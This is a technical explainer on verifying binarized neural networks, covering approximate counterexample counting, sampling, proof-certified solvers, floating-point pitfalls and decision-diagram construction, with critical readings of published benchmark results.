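A tool can count counterexamples by counting the satisfying assignments of the robustness formula, provided that each counterexample corresponds to exactly one assignment. Translating cardinality constraints into clauses can break this condition by adding variables that may be free to take either value. SAT solving allows this because it only requires the translated formula to be satisfiable when the original is.

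Baluta and colleagues give the example x1 + x3 ≥ 2, which only x1 = x3 = 1 satisfies. Their translation sorts the two inputs and requires the second sorted value, y2, to be 1. The clauses don't fix the first sorted value, y1, so the formula has two satisfying assignments for one input. With thousands of such variables, the count could be too high by an enormous factor.

They solve this by counting only the distinct settings of the input bits, which is called projected model counting. The count is correct if every counterexample extends to at least one satisfying assignment of the clauses, and every satisfying assignment contains a counterexample. Baluta and colleagues call a translation with both properties equi-witnessable. They prove that the properties still hold when formulas are joined with "and", so they can translate each neuron separately. The sequential counter described earlier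 avoids the problem in another way, because its "if and only if" rules give every extra variable a single possible value.

### Why exact counting is hard

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. In a formula made of "and" terms joined by "or", satisfying any one term satisfies the whole formula, but the terms can overlap, so adding up their solutions counts some assignments more than once. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013), in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, note that counting is #P-complete for these formulas, as it is for lists of clauses. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest in it.

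Baluta and colleagues prove that counting for BNNs is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P. Like Goyal and Dutta, they turn a list of clauses into a network of "or" and "and" neurons. The network assigns class 1 to exactly those inputs that satisfy every clause.

The printed construction needs two corrections. Its "or" neuron adds m to a sum of m values, each +1 or −1, and fires when the total is at least zero, so it always fires. The constant should be m − 1. The construction also gives each occurrence of a variable its own network input, so setting one copy of x1 to 1 and the other to 0 would satisfy both the clause x1 and the clause ¬x1. The clause neurons should share their inputs, with a weight of 0 for any variable a clause doesn't contain.

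As with the yes/no question, the result covers neighbourhoods when the radius is part of the problem instance, but not when it is small and fixed.

### Halving the solutions

An approximate counter lists only the solutions in a small random part of the input space and scales up the count. It selects that part with XOR constraints. For each constraint, it includes each input bit with probability ½ and requires the number of ones among the included bits to be even or odd, also chosen at random. Any given input satisfies a constraint with probability ½, so on average one constraint keeps half of the solutions and m constraints keep one in 2ᵐ.

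At r = 3, the neighbourhood of u contains 11 counterexamples. Suppose the counter can list at most five. It first requires an even number of ones among x1, x3 and x4, which leaves seven counterexamples. That is still too many, so it also requires an even number of ones among x1 and x2. Three remain: (0,0,0,0,0), (0,0,1,1,0) and (1,1,0,1,1). Two constraints divide the space into four parts, so the estimate is 3 × 4 = 12. If the second constraint had required an odd number, four counterexamples would have remained and the estimate would have been 16.

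Larger parts give estimates with smaller relative error. For any two different inputs, whether one satisfies the constraints is independent of whether the other does, so the standard deviation of the number of solutions left is at most the square root of its average. If the average is 50, the standard deviation is at most about seven, or 14% of the average.

ApproxMC, the counter that Chakraborty and colleagues introduced, turns this into a guarantee. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, describe a recent version:

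1. Choose a tolerance ε, and calculate a threshold of 9.84·(1 + ε/(1 + ε))·(1 + 1/ε)².
2. Ask a SAT solver for solutions one at a time, up to the threshold. If there are fewer, return the exact number and stop.
3. Otherwise, add random XOR constraints until the number of remaining solutions, c, falls below the threshold, and record c·2ᵐ.
4. Repeat the third step with new constraints, and return the median of the recorded estimates.

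The median makes the result more reliable because it can only be badly wrong if at least half of the rounds are. If N is the true count and C is the returned estimate, the guarantee is

Pr[N/(1 + ε) ≤ C ≤ (1 + ε)·N] ≥ 1 − δ

where 1 − δ is the confidence. Baluta and colleagues used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, which are also the counter's defaults. An estimate of 1,000 then means a true count between about 556 and 1,800, with a confidence of 80%. The probability comes from the counter's random choices, so at least four runs in five will give an estimate within the tolerance.

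At this tolerance the threshold is about 72, so counts below it are exact. A count of zero is a full proof of robustness, because the solver establishes it with an ordinary proof that the formula is unsatisfiable.

Tightening the tolerance to ε = 0.1 raises the threshold to about 1,300 solutions. On three formulas, Baluta and colleagues found that this took 16 times as long on average. But the estimates differed by at most about 10% across all the tolerances they tried, so the guarantee at ε = 0.8 was quite pessimistic, at least for these formulas.

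### What NPAQ found

Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier), translates a BNN and a property into clauses and passes them to ApproxMC. They tested it on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, which gave 1,056 formulas. NPAQ solved 1,025 of them (97.1%) within 24 hours each. Of the 31 failures, 26 were robustness questions.

The first set of robustness questions covers four networks and 30 random test images. The table gives the average share of counterexamples. The first share covers the whole neighbourhood of radius 2, but the others cover only the inputs at *exactly* the stated distance, so they aren't shares of R(u, 3), R(u, 4) and R(u, 5).

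| Neurons per hidden layer | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | Exactly 3 | Exactly 4 | Exactly 5 | Unsolved, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% | 22 |

Baluta and colleagues conclude that the most accurate network also has the most counterexamples, but this is true only at five flips. At that distance, NPAQ solved 13 of the network's 30 questions, so the network's average covers fewer than half of the images. At every smaller distance, the network with layers of 50 and 20 has more counterexamples than the most accurate one. Baluta and colleagues also say that the single-layer network has the fewest, but the network with layers of 100 and 50 has fewer at every distance except five.

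These averages are also a poor guide to the effect of noise that usually flips one bit, since 4,950 of the 5,051 inputs within two flips are exactly two flips away.

The second set of questions concerned adversarial training, which adds counterexamples to the training data. One defence generated all the counterexamples in advance and retrained the network on them together with the original images. The other generated them during retraining and used them to replace half of each batch. Baluta and colleagues saved each network after one and five passes through the data and compared the average number of counterexamples within two flips.

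| Neurons per hidden layer | No defence | Generated in advance, 1 pass | In advance, 5 passes | Generated during training, 1 pass | During training, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 561 | 942 | 776 | 615 | 960 |
| 50, 20 | 789 | 1,063 | 1,249 | 664 | 932 |
| 100, 50 | 518 | 639 | 431 | 961 | 804 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 664 | 607 | 890 | 549 | 619 |

The undefended network had fewer counterexamples in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Baluta and colleagues take this as support for an earlier suggestion that plain BNNs are more robust than adversarially trained ones. The evidence is weak, partly because three of the four defended versions of the largest network did better than the original. No single comparison is certain under the guarantee either. Each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8, so two estimates must differ by a factor of at least 3.24 before their order is certain, and the largest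 ratio in the table is 1.86. The real errors are probably much smaller, and they can be checked directly against the exact counts that Zhang and colleagues later obtained from decision diagrams.

These questions needed no approximation, because running the network on all 5,051 inputs gives the exact count in a fraction of a second. Even at five flips, running it on all 75 million inputs would take a little over a minute at the rate of a million per second assumed earlier, but NPAQ left 21 of the five-flip questions unsolved after 24 hours each.

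The tool's other two uses involve too many inputs to enumerate. One concerns trojan attacks, which train a network to give the attacker's chosen class whenever an image contains a trigger pattern. There are 2⁹⁶ possible images with the trigger. In one case, a trojaned network gave the attacker's class for 68% of test images with the trigger, but for only 6% of all possible images with it. The other use concerns fairness in networks that predict income from 66 yes/no features. Changing a person's recorded gender, race or marital status changed the prediction for about 19% of all possible inputs. Both percentages count every combination of bits equally, so most of the images behind the 6% figure look like static, and the 19% figure includes combinations of features that no real person has.

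Counters have since become faster. Yang and colleagues combined ApproxMC with their own solver and tested the combination on the 960 robustness questions. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, it finished 868, compared with 770 for ApproxMC on clauses and 424 for Ganak, an exact counter. The same solver needed at most 75 seconds to decide whether a counterexample existed for each question, so in practice counting is still much harder than deciding.

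### Sampling the neighbourhood

A simpler method is to test random inputs from the neighbourhood and report the share that the network misclassifies. To sample R(u, r) uniformly, a program picks a distance k with probability C(n, k)/|R(u, r)| and then flips k random bits of u. The number of samples needed depends on the share p of counterexamples and hardly at all on the size of the neighbourhood. By Chebyshev's inequality, about 25·(1 − p)/p samples are enough to match NPAQ's guarantee of an estimate within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence.

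For a share of 16.5%, that is about 130 samples. With 10,000 samples, the estimate would usually be within 0.7 percentage points of the true share. The smallest share that NPAQ reported for a trojan attack, 0.15%, needs about 17,000 samples. Sampling could therefore have produced most of NPAQ's published percentages in well under a second.

Baluta and colleagues reject sampling because it fails for rare events, and they are right that it fails when counterexamples are rare. If none of a million random inputs from R(u, 4) on a 784-pixel image is a counterexample, we can be 95% confident that counterexamples make up less than about 3 in a million of the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood has 15.7 billion inputs, so there could still be up to about 47,000 counterexamples. If there is only one, a million samples have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of including it. Random sampling cannot prove that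 there are none unless it covers every input in the neighbourhood.

Some questions only require knowing whether the share of misclassified inputs is below a chosen limit. PROVERO, the tool from the 2020 paper by Baluta, Chua and colleagues, tests this without estimating the share. A standard formula requires over 55 million samples to estimate any share to within 0.05 percentage points with 99% confidence. PROVERO starts with easier comparisons and stops as soon as one shows whether the share is below the limit. If the limit is 10% and the true share is 30%, it needs 4,246 samples. Because it only has to run the network, it also works on image classifiers with tens of millions of neurons.

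*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multi-level splitting to find rarer counterexamples. This method draws random inputs and keeps those with the lowest margins, say the lowest 10%. It makes altered copies of these, rejecting any change that raises the margin above the current cutoff, and again keeps the lowest 10%. It repeats this until the cutoff reaches zero. The estimated share of misclassified inputs is the product of the fractions kept, so seven rounds can reach a share of one in ten million. The estimate has no proven error bound, and the method returns zero if the estimate falls below a preset minimum. The method may also suit BNNs less well than other networks, because their margins change in discrete steps. In the five-input example, the margin has only four possible values, which leaves little room for intermediate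 cutoffs.

Approximate counting has a clear advantage when counterexamples are too numerous to list but too rare to estimate by sampling. Suppose 50,000 of the 319 trillion inputs within six flips of a 784-pixel image are counterexamples. Sampling would need about 160 billion runs of the network to match NPAQ's guarantee, which would take nearly two days at a million runs per second. Adding about ten XOR constraints would reduce the 50,000 counterexamples to around 50, which a solver could list if it can handle the formula. NPAQ's robustness tests stopped at 100 pixels and five flips, so they don't show whether a solver can handle a problem this large.

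## Can a "robust" verdict itself be wrong?

A "robust" verdict can be wrong if the solver has a bug, if the formula doesn't describe the network correctly, or if the network in use computes something slightly different from the network in the formula. Anyone can check a "not robust" verdict by running the network on the counterexample that comes with it, but a "robust" verdict has no such check.

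Verifiers make mistakes. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, report how general-purpose tools handled 45 questions about their road-sign BNNs in the 2023 verification contest. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 39 but received penalties on three of them. Marabou gave 18 correct answers and one incorrect one. Some penalties were for a missing counterexample, so the figures don't show how many "robust" verdicts were false.

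The contest can't catch every error, because nobody knows the right answers in advance. Under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. But when tools disagree, a "robust" verdict counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, so the error goes unnoticed if every tool misses the counterexample.

### Proofs of "robust" verdicts

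In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) guard against solver bugs by having the solver output a proof whenever it finds a formula unsatisfiable. A separate program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the solver.

The proof is a list of clauses, each of which must follow from the formula and the clauses before it. The last is the empty clause, which has no literals and so can't be true. For the input (1,1,1,0,1) at radius 1, which an earlier section showed to be robust, the main steps are the clauses x1, x2, x3 and the empty clause. To check the clause x1, the checker assumes x1 = 0 and propagates until it reaches a contradiction.

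The solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, stores each neuron as a single cardinality constraint, so the proof also has to justify what the solver infers from that constraint. For example, the solver may write the clause ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ h1 and name h1's constraint as the reason. The checker confirms this by counting. If x1, x2 and x3 are all true, h1 has reached its threshold of 3 and must be on. The solver records such clauses only to explain a contradiction, which keeps the proof short. Yang and colleagues also had to switch off two of the solver's simplification techniques because their proof format couldn't represent them.

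Before the checker runs, another program adds hints to the proof about which earlier lines justify each step. A mistake in the hints can make the checker reject a valid proof, but can't make it accept an invalid one. The checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, has a formal proof of correctness that extends down to its machine code.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the 960 robustness questions that Baluta and colleagues built, 125 of which have the answer "robust". They compared it with a solver that works on clauses and one that works on pseudo-Boolean constraints, and gave each program 500 seconds per question.

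| Solver and checker | How the solver stores a neuron | Questions solved, of 125 | Proofs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL and cake_lpr | Many clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat and VeriPB | Pseudo-Boolean constraints | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN and cake_xlrup-BNN | One cardinality constraint | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat solved almost as many questions as the new solver, but VeriPB could check only about half of RoundingSat's proofs in time. Yang and colleagues did not run VeriPB's formally verified checker, so the checks on these 67 proofs are less trustworthy than those in the other two rows.

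MiniSatCS, the solver Jia and Rinard built for BNNs, also answered all 960 questions, in at most 309 seconds each. But it doesn't produce proofs, so its "robust" verdicts depend on its code being correct. Solvers for the integer programs described earlier usually calculate in floating point, so rounding errors can also affect their verdicts, even when the network contains only whole numbers.

### A bug that testing missed

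The checker helped Yang and colleagues while they were developing the solver. CryptoMiniSat-BNN counts each neuron's true and unassigned literals. It "watches" each literal, updating the counts when the literal's variable gets a value.

The solver always stores constraints in the form "at least k literals are true". When it learns that a neuron is off, it therefore has to rewrite the constraint with every literal negated. For h2 in the five-input example, the constraint for "off" is

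¬x1 + ¬x2 + x3 + ¬x4 + x5 ≥ 3

The solver negated the literals in the constraint but not in the watches. Setting x1 to 1 then added one to the count of true literals, although the constraint now contained ¬x1.

In the example, this bug could have produced a false "robust" verdict. At u = (1,1,1,0,0) and radius 1, the only counterexample is (1,0,1,0,0), where h2 is off. The rewritten constraint holds there because ¬x2, x3 and ¬x4 are true. With the old watches, however, the solver would count only two true literals, x1 and ¬x5, where it needs three, so it would wrongly detect a contradiction and discard the counterexample. A proof checker would reject this step because the clause the solver records doesn't follow from the constraint.

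Yang and colleagues discovered the bug when they ran benchmarks through the checker, and they say it was hard to find with ordinary tests. Earlier work on certified counting by Tan and colleagues had uncovered another bug in CryptoMiniSat, in its handling of XOR constraints, which routine testing with random formulas had also missed.

### What a certified count leaves to chance

A count needs more evidence than a yes-or-no verdict, because the approximate counter runs several rounds (nine at the default settings), each with its own random XOR constraints.

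For each round, the certificate that Tan and colleagues designed records how many XOR constraints the counter used, the solutions that remained, and enough solutions from one constraint earlier to show that the counter didn't stop too late. The checker tests every listed solution and requires a proof that the list of remaining solutions is complete. It doesn't need to check how the counter found the right number of constraints, so it can skip most of the counter's work.

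The certificate can't guarantee that the random constraints gave an accurate estimate. A trusted source supplies the same random bits to the counter and the checker, and the checker confirms that the counter used them correctly, but some random bits lead to an estimate outside the stated tolerance. Tan and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the checker accepts such an estimate with probability at most δ, however many bugs the counter has. The default δ is 0.2, so up to one run in five could end with a certified count outside the tolerance.

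This guarantee applies to a single run with fresh random bits. If someone repeats the run ten times and publishes only the most favourable count, the chance that at least one of the ten estimates is bad can be as high as 89%. The random bits also have to be unbiased. Tan and colleagues found that the existing counter's were slightly biased, and they fixed this along with an endless loop that certain random seeds could trigger.

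The verdict does not depend on chance when there are few enough counterexamples to list without XOR constraints. The certificate then contains the complete list and a proof that there are no others.

With a limit of 5,000 seconds per question, the new counter finished 832 of the 960 questions, and its checker confirmed 827 of the counts (86% of all questions). The older version, which works on clauses, finished 663, but its checker confirmed only 41 (4%). The older version's certificates have to give a value for every variable in every listed solution, including the variables that the translation into clauses adds. Yang and colleagues also report a 218-fold average speedup, but it covers only the questions that both versions could certify, of which there are at most 41.

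### Does the formula describe the network?

A proof shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, but not that the formula matches the network. Yang and colleagues define a BNN as having whole-number biases, so their certificates take each neuron's threshold as given. A trained network's thresholds have to be calculated from its batch-normalisation constants, and a program that does this in floating point can get them wrong.

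Floating-point numbers have a limited number of digits, so a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. The error is usually tiny, but the threshold formula ends by rounding up to a whole number, which can turn a tiny error into an error of 1.

Suppose h2 in the example has a bias of 2.3 and a batch-normalisation mean of 3.3, with α = σ = 1 and γ = 0. Its threshold is ½·(5 + 3.3 − 2.3) = 3, the same as before. But in standard 64-bit arithmetic, 5 + 3.3 − 2.3 comes out as 6.000000000000001. Half of that is slightly more than 3, so the threshold is rounded up to 4. In the network itself, the neuron still fires when three literals are true, because 1 + 2.3 − 3.3 comes out as exactly 0.

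This is enough to cause a false "robust" verdict. The input (0,0,0,1,1) has class 0. Flipping x2 gives h2 and h3 three true literals each, so both fire and the network outputs class 1. In the formula, h2 needs four true literals, so it stays off and the class remains 0. None of the other four single flips changes the class either. The solver would therefore report that the network is robust at radius 1, and a checker would accept the proof because it is valid for the network with the wrong threshold.

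The encoder can avoid this in two simple ways. Every floating-point number is an exact fraction, so the encoder can calculate the threshold with fractions and round only at the end. Alternatively, it can run the network's own code for each possible number of true literals, from 0 to n, and see where the output changes. This needs only n + 1 short calculations per neuron, and it would also catch the reversed inequality in the 2018 encoding described earlier, as well as smaller omissions. For example, batch-normalisation code usually adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root (0.00001 in Jia and Rinard's networks), and an encoder that leaves it out will shift some thresholds slightly.

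The output block needs similar care because Jia and Rinard use batch normalisation there too, which makes the class scores real numbers. They make all the classes share one scale and one variance so that the comparison between two classes becomes a cardinality constraint. This did not reduce accuracy on a small CIFAR-10 network (55.22%, against 54.74% with separate values). Removing batch normalisation from the output block, which would leave whole-number scores, reduced accuracy to 52.04%.

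Whole-number scores have no rounding error, but they tie much more often than real-valued scores. If the example had a fourth hidden neuron, the two classes would tie whenever two neurons were on and two were off. Frequent ties make the mismatch in tie-breaking rules described earlier more likely to matter. Real-valued scores can also tie by accident, when two slightly different scores round to the same number.

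### Does the device compute the same function?

Even a correct formula describes an idealised network, and the device that runs the network may calculate differently. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can invalidate a "robust" verdict for ordinary real-valued networks. They used MIPVerify, a verifier based on integer programming, and five implementations of the same network on processors and graphics cards.

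*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* starts with 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images that MIPVerify had declared robust. It darkens each image until the verifier only just declares it robust, then finds the input in its neighbourhood with the smallest margin. It then tries to change the running network's answer by making random changes of less than a millionth to that input. Across five implementations of the network, this worked in 82 of 320 cases. The most vulnerable implementation used a fast convolution method, and its answer changed for 7 of the MNIST images and 25 of the CIFAR-10 images.

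Jia and Rinard chose these images to be as close as possible to the edge of robustness, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of all "robust" verdicts are false. But an attacker who designs the network can do far more damage. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect how a device does its arithmetic. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit floating point and 1 in 64-bit. A neuron that computes this sum can activate a hidden part of the network on only one kind of device. One such network classified 98.11% of the MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. All eight verifiers they tested missed this backdoor.

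The organisers of the 2026 verification contest faced the same problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the border between two classes may be valid in one version of the software and invalid in another. The organisers therefore ran every counterexample in one fixed version. If a counterexample was valid only with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, the tool that found it still got full points. The organisers didn't penalise other tools for answering "robust" in that case, so both answers could earn points.

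### How much do whole numbers help?

Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's values to coarse steps, so that the gaps between possible values are larger than any rounding error. Rounding each result to the nearest allowed value then removes the error. They point to BNNs as an extreme case.

32-bit floating-point hardware computes a BNN's weighted sums exactly for any neuron with up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. The inputs and weights are +1 and −1, so every partial sum is a whole number, and the format represents all whole numbers up to 2²⁴ exactly. The order of addition therefore doesn't affect the result. The backdoor described above won't work either, because it needs a weight of 2²⁴. Errors are more likely in shorter formats such as the 16-bit bfloat16, which represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. A neuron with 784 inputs could get a wrong sum if the hardware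 added them up in that format.

The rest of the network may still use real numbers. The most accurate of Postovan and Erașcu's road-sign networks has 1,772,896 binary parameters and 2,368 real ones. Its first layer takes ordinary pixel values, because binarizing them reduced accuracy drastically. Yang and colleagues' claim that BNNs eliminate floating-point issues is true of the networks they define, but not of this one. To avoid these issues entirely, a device has to store the whole-number thresholds from the formula and compare its counts with them directly, instead of running batch normalisation.

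Whole-number arithmetic inside the network also can't fix errors made before the image reaches it. A camera produces grey levels, and another program shrinks the image, usually by averaging neighbouring pixels, and turns each pixel black or white. If an average falls almost exactly on the threshold between black and white, two image libraries may round it differently and produce different bits.

A Hamming-distance guarantee can cover some of these differences. If the device's version of an image differs from the verified version u in d pixels, and the network is robust on R(u, r), then every input within r − d flips of the device's version gets the expected class. For example, with r = 3 and one wrong pixel, the device still outputs the expected class after any two more flips. If more than r pixels differ, the proof doesn't cover the device's version of the image.

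## How is a network turned into a decision diagram for one neighbourhood?

A SAT solver has to start a new search for each question about a neighbourhood. A decision diagram takes longer to build, but once it exists, a program can count the counterexamples in R(u, r), sort them by class or look for features they share without running the network again. The diagrams in this section are region-restricted, meaning they are guaranteed to agree with the network only on inputs in R(u, r).

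In the five-input example, with u = (1,1,1,0,0) and r = 2, the neighbourhood has 16 inputs and one counterexample, (1,0,1,0,0). A diagram for class 0 can test x1 to x5 in turn and end at 1 only if every bit matches that counterexample. We can easily draw this diagram by hand because we already know the counterexample, but a construction method has to build it from the network alone.

Shih, Darwiche and Choi introduced a method in 2019 that learns the diagram through queries about the network. BDD4BNN, the 2021 tool of Zhang and colleagues, builds the diagram from the neurons instead. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) attributes BDD4BNN's greater efficiency to its use of the network's internal structure.

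### Learning the diagram from questions

The learner keeps a draft diagram and corrects it with two kinds of query. A membership query runs the network once to get its output on one input. An equivalence query checks whether the draft agrees with the network on every input in the region. As *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) explains, the method translates both the network and the diagram into clauses and passes them to a SAT solver. The formula also contains the region's constraint and the condition that the two outputs differ. If the formula is satisfiable, the solver's assignment contains an input on which the draft is wrong.

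Suppose a simplified learner is working on R(u, 2), and its first draft always outputs 1, the class of u. The solver returns (1,0,1,0,0), where the network outputs 0. This input differs from u only in x2, so the learner adds a test of x2. The new draft outputs 1 when x2 is 1 and 0 otherwise.

That draft is wrong about other inputs. The solver might next return (0,0,1,0,0), where the network outputs 1. This input differs from (1,0,1,0,0) only in x1, so the learner adds a test of x1, and the diagram now outputs 1 whenever x1 is 0. The diagram and the network then disagree at three more inputs, (1,0,0,0,0), (1,0,1,1,0) and (1,0,1,0,1), which lead to tests of x3, x4 and x5. The sixth equivalence query finds no disagreement, so the diagram is finished.

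Each difference here involved a single bit. When two inputs with different outputs differ in many bits, membership queries can find a bit that changes the output. For example, u has class 1 and (0,0,0,1,1) has class 0. Copying the first three bits of the second input into u gives (0,0,0,0,0), and the network outputs 0. Copying only the first two gives (0,0,1,0,0), and the network outputs 1. These two results differ only in x3, so the search found a bit that changes the output in two runs of the network. Each run halves the number of candidate bits, so the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of bits.

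Membership queries also help the learner share nodes. Two partial inputs can lead to the same node only if the network gives the same output for both whenever their remaining bits are filled in the same way. The learner can't try every completion, so it compares the partial inputs on a few and separates them later if it finds a difference.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, the journal version of the BDD4BNN paper, give the cost of the learning method. If the finished diagram has n nodes and the network has m input bits, the learner needs n equivalence queries and

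6n² + n·log(m)

membership queries. (They write that the diagram answers the membership queries, but this must be a slip, because the draft can't supply the output that the learner is trying to find out.) A diagram with 6,048 nodes could therefore take 6,048 calls to the SAT solver and about 219 million runs of the network. The runs would take under four minutes at a million per second. The solver calls are the expensive part, since each one is a search over the whole region.

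If the network is robust, the learner can finish after one equivalence query. Its first draft outputs the class of u everywhere, so checking whether the draft is ever wrong is the same as checking robustness.

Joining the start of one input to the end of another can produce an input outside the neighbourhood. The equivalence queries don't check the draft diagram on such inputs, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the learned diagram may disagree with the network on them.

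The method described so far learns a function with two possible outputs. A ten-class network needs either a separate diagram for each class or a single diagram with more than two end nodes. Nakamura (2024) extends this kind of learning to the latter.

### Building the diagram from the neurons

BDD4BNN treats both the neighbourhood and the neurons as cardinality constraints, which have small diagrams. For the constraint "at least k of n literals are true", each node represents how many literals have been true so far and how many have been false. A path ends at 1 as soon as k literals are true, and at 0 as soon as n − k + 1 are false. The nodes form a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns, so the diagram has k·(n − k + 1) nodes plus the two end nodes.

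In the example, R(u, 2) requires at least three of five literals to be true, which gives a 3 × 3 grid of nine nodes. For a 784-pixel image and r = 4, at least 780 literals must be true, so the grid has 780 × 5 = 3,900 nodes and represents 15.7 billion inputs. The diagram for a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 has about 154,000 nodes.

The tool then works through the network one block at a time. For the example and r = 2, the steps are as follows.

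1. Build the diagram for R(u, 2).
2. For each hidden neuron, build a diagram that links its output variable to its constraint, such as h2 ↔ (x1 + x2 + ¬x3 + x4 + ¬x5 ≥ 3).
3. Combine these diagrams with "and". The result records which hidden values each input in the neighbourhood produces.
4. Drop the input variables to find the set of hidden values that at least one input produces.
5. For each class, build a diagram of the hidden values in that set that lead to the class.
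6. Join the results of steps 3 and 5 and drop the hidden variables. This leaves one diagram per class, over the input bits alone.

The third step sorts the 16 inputs into four groups.

| Hidden values (h1, h2, h3) | Inputs in R(u, 2) | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 5 | 1 |
| (1,1,0) | 5 | 1 |
| (1,0,1) | 5 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | 0 |

Only these four of the eight possible combinations of three bits can occur, so the tool can ignore the other four in the output block. After the last step, the class 0 diagram has five nodes and contains only (1,0,1,0,0). The class 1 diagram has 12 nodes and contains the other 15 inputs. For a network with more hidden layers, the tool repeats the middle steps, using the reachable outputs of each block as the allowed inputs of the next.

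When the network is robust, the diagram for the expected class is the same as the diagram of the neighbourhood. For example, Zhang and colleagues report 3,901 nodes for an image of a 0 that a 784-input network classifies the same way after any four or fewer flips. These are the 3,900 nodes of the grid plus one end node, since their software can represent both end nodes with one.

Combining the diagrams is the difficult step. Joining two diagrams with "and" can produce a diagram with as many nodes as the product of their sizes, and dropping variables takes exponential time in the worst case. Two design choices keep the diagram sizes and running time manageable in practice.

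The more important technique, which Zhang and colleagues call input propagation, keeps only the values that inputs in the neighbourhood can produce. A layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of outputs, but a neighbourhood with 5,051 inputs can produce at most 5,051 of them. They tested this on two networks with 100 inputs, one with hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons and the other with 100 and 50. At r = 2, construction with input propagation took 0.42 seconds for the first network and 1.7 seconds for the second. Without it, every run exceeded eight hours or 256 GB of memory.

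The other choice is the order in which the tool combines the neurons of a block. BDD4BNN splits the neurons into two halves, builds a diagram for each half in the same way, and joins the two. Adding the neurons one at a time to a single diagram would take the same number of joins, but almost every join would involve a large diagram. For the network with layers of 100 and 50 at r = 4, splitting the neurons reduced the time from 6,319 to 1,599 seconds.

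### Both methods on the same network

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared their tool, BDD4BNN, with a published result for the learning method, which took 403 seconds on a network with 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two classes at r = 6. BDD4BNN took about three seconds at the same radius on a larger network with ten hidden neurons and ten classes. Because the networks and images were different, these times give only a rough idea of the difference in speed.

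The 2023 paper repeats the comparison on the learning paper's network, which distinguishes the digits 0 and 8 in 8 × 8 images with 94% accuracy. The test used an image of each digit and a drawing of a smiling face, which the network classifies as a 0. The table gives some of the results. The direct method ran on one core.

| Image | r | Learned diagram: nodes | Learning time | Direct diagram: nodes | Direct time |
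|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 5 | 1 | 1.7 s | 1 | under 0.01 s |
| Digit 0 | 6 | 509 | 437 s | 718 | under 0.01 s |
| Digit 0 | 7 | 2,202 | 2,210 s | 2,437 | 0.01 s |
| Digit 8 | 6 | 765 | 606 s | 1,221 | 0.02 s |
| Smile | 3 | 1,437 | 430 s | 1,621 | 0.02 s |
| Smile | 4 | 6,048 | 3,481 s | 5,875 | 0.04 s |
| Smile | 5 | 12,297 | 25,645 s | 13,127 | 0.09 s |
| Smile | 6 | not finished | over 8 hours | 31,067 | 0.25 s |

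The direct method was about 285,000 times faster than the learning method on the smile at r = 5. This network suits the direct method especially well because its five hidden neurons have at most 32 combinations of outputs. The learning method makes little use of that structure, since it treats the network mostly as a black box and builds the diagram piece by piece.

Learning was also slow compared with enumeration. The neighbourhood at r = 5 has 8.3 million inputs, and a program that checks a million inputs per second could check them all in about eight seconds.

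The node counts explain why the smile took longer more directly than how different it looks from a real 0, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues suggest. The network is robust around the digit 0 up to five flips, so the learner only had to confirm a one-node diagram. The smile has counterexamples at two flips, so its diagram needs more nodes. The time per node also rises with the radius, from 0.11 seconds for the smile at r = 2 to 2.1 seconds at r = 5, probably because each solver call searches a larger region with a more complicated draft.

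### How large can the network and the radius be?

The main 2021 test used ten images for each of eight networks trained on MNIST, and ran on one core with an eight-hour limit. BDD4BNN finished all 80 cases at each r up to 4, 75 at r = 5 and 48 at r = 6. The table gives average times for the finished cases, with the number finished in brackets where it is below ten.

| Inputs | Neurons per hidden layer | r = 4 | r = 5 | r = 6 |
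|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 0.1 s | 0.7 s | 2.9 s |
| 100 | 50 | 109 s | 2,293 s | 17,811 s (5) |
| 100 | 100 | 653 s | 17,399 s (9) | none finished |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 45 s | 1,147 s | 12,491 s (9) |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 1,429 s | 17,039 s (6) | none finished |
| 100 | 50, 30, 30 | 101 s | 1,910 s | 20,484 s (5) |
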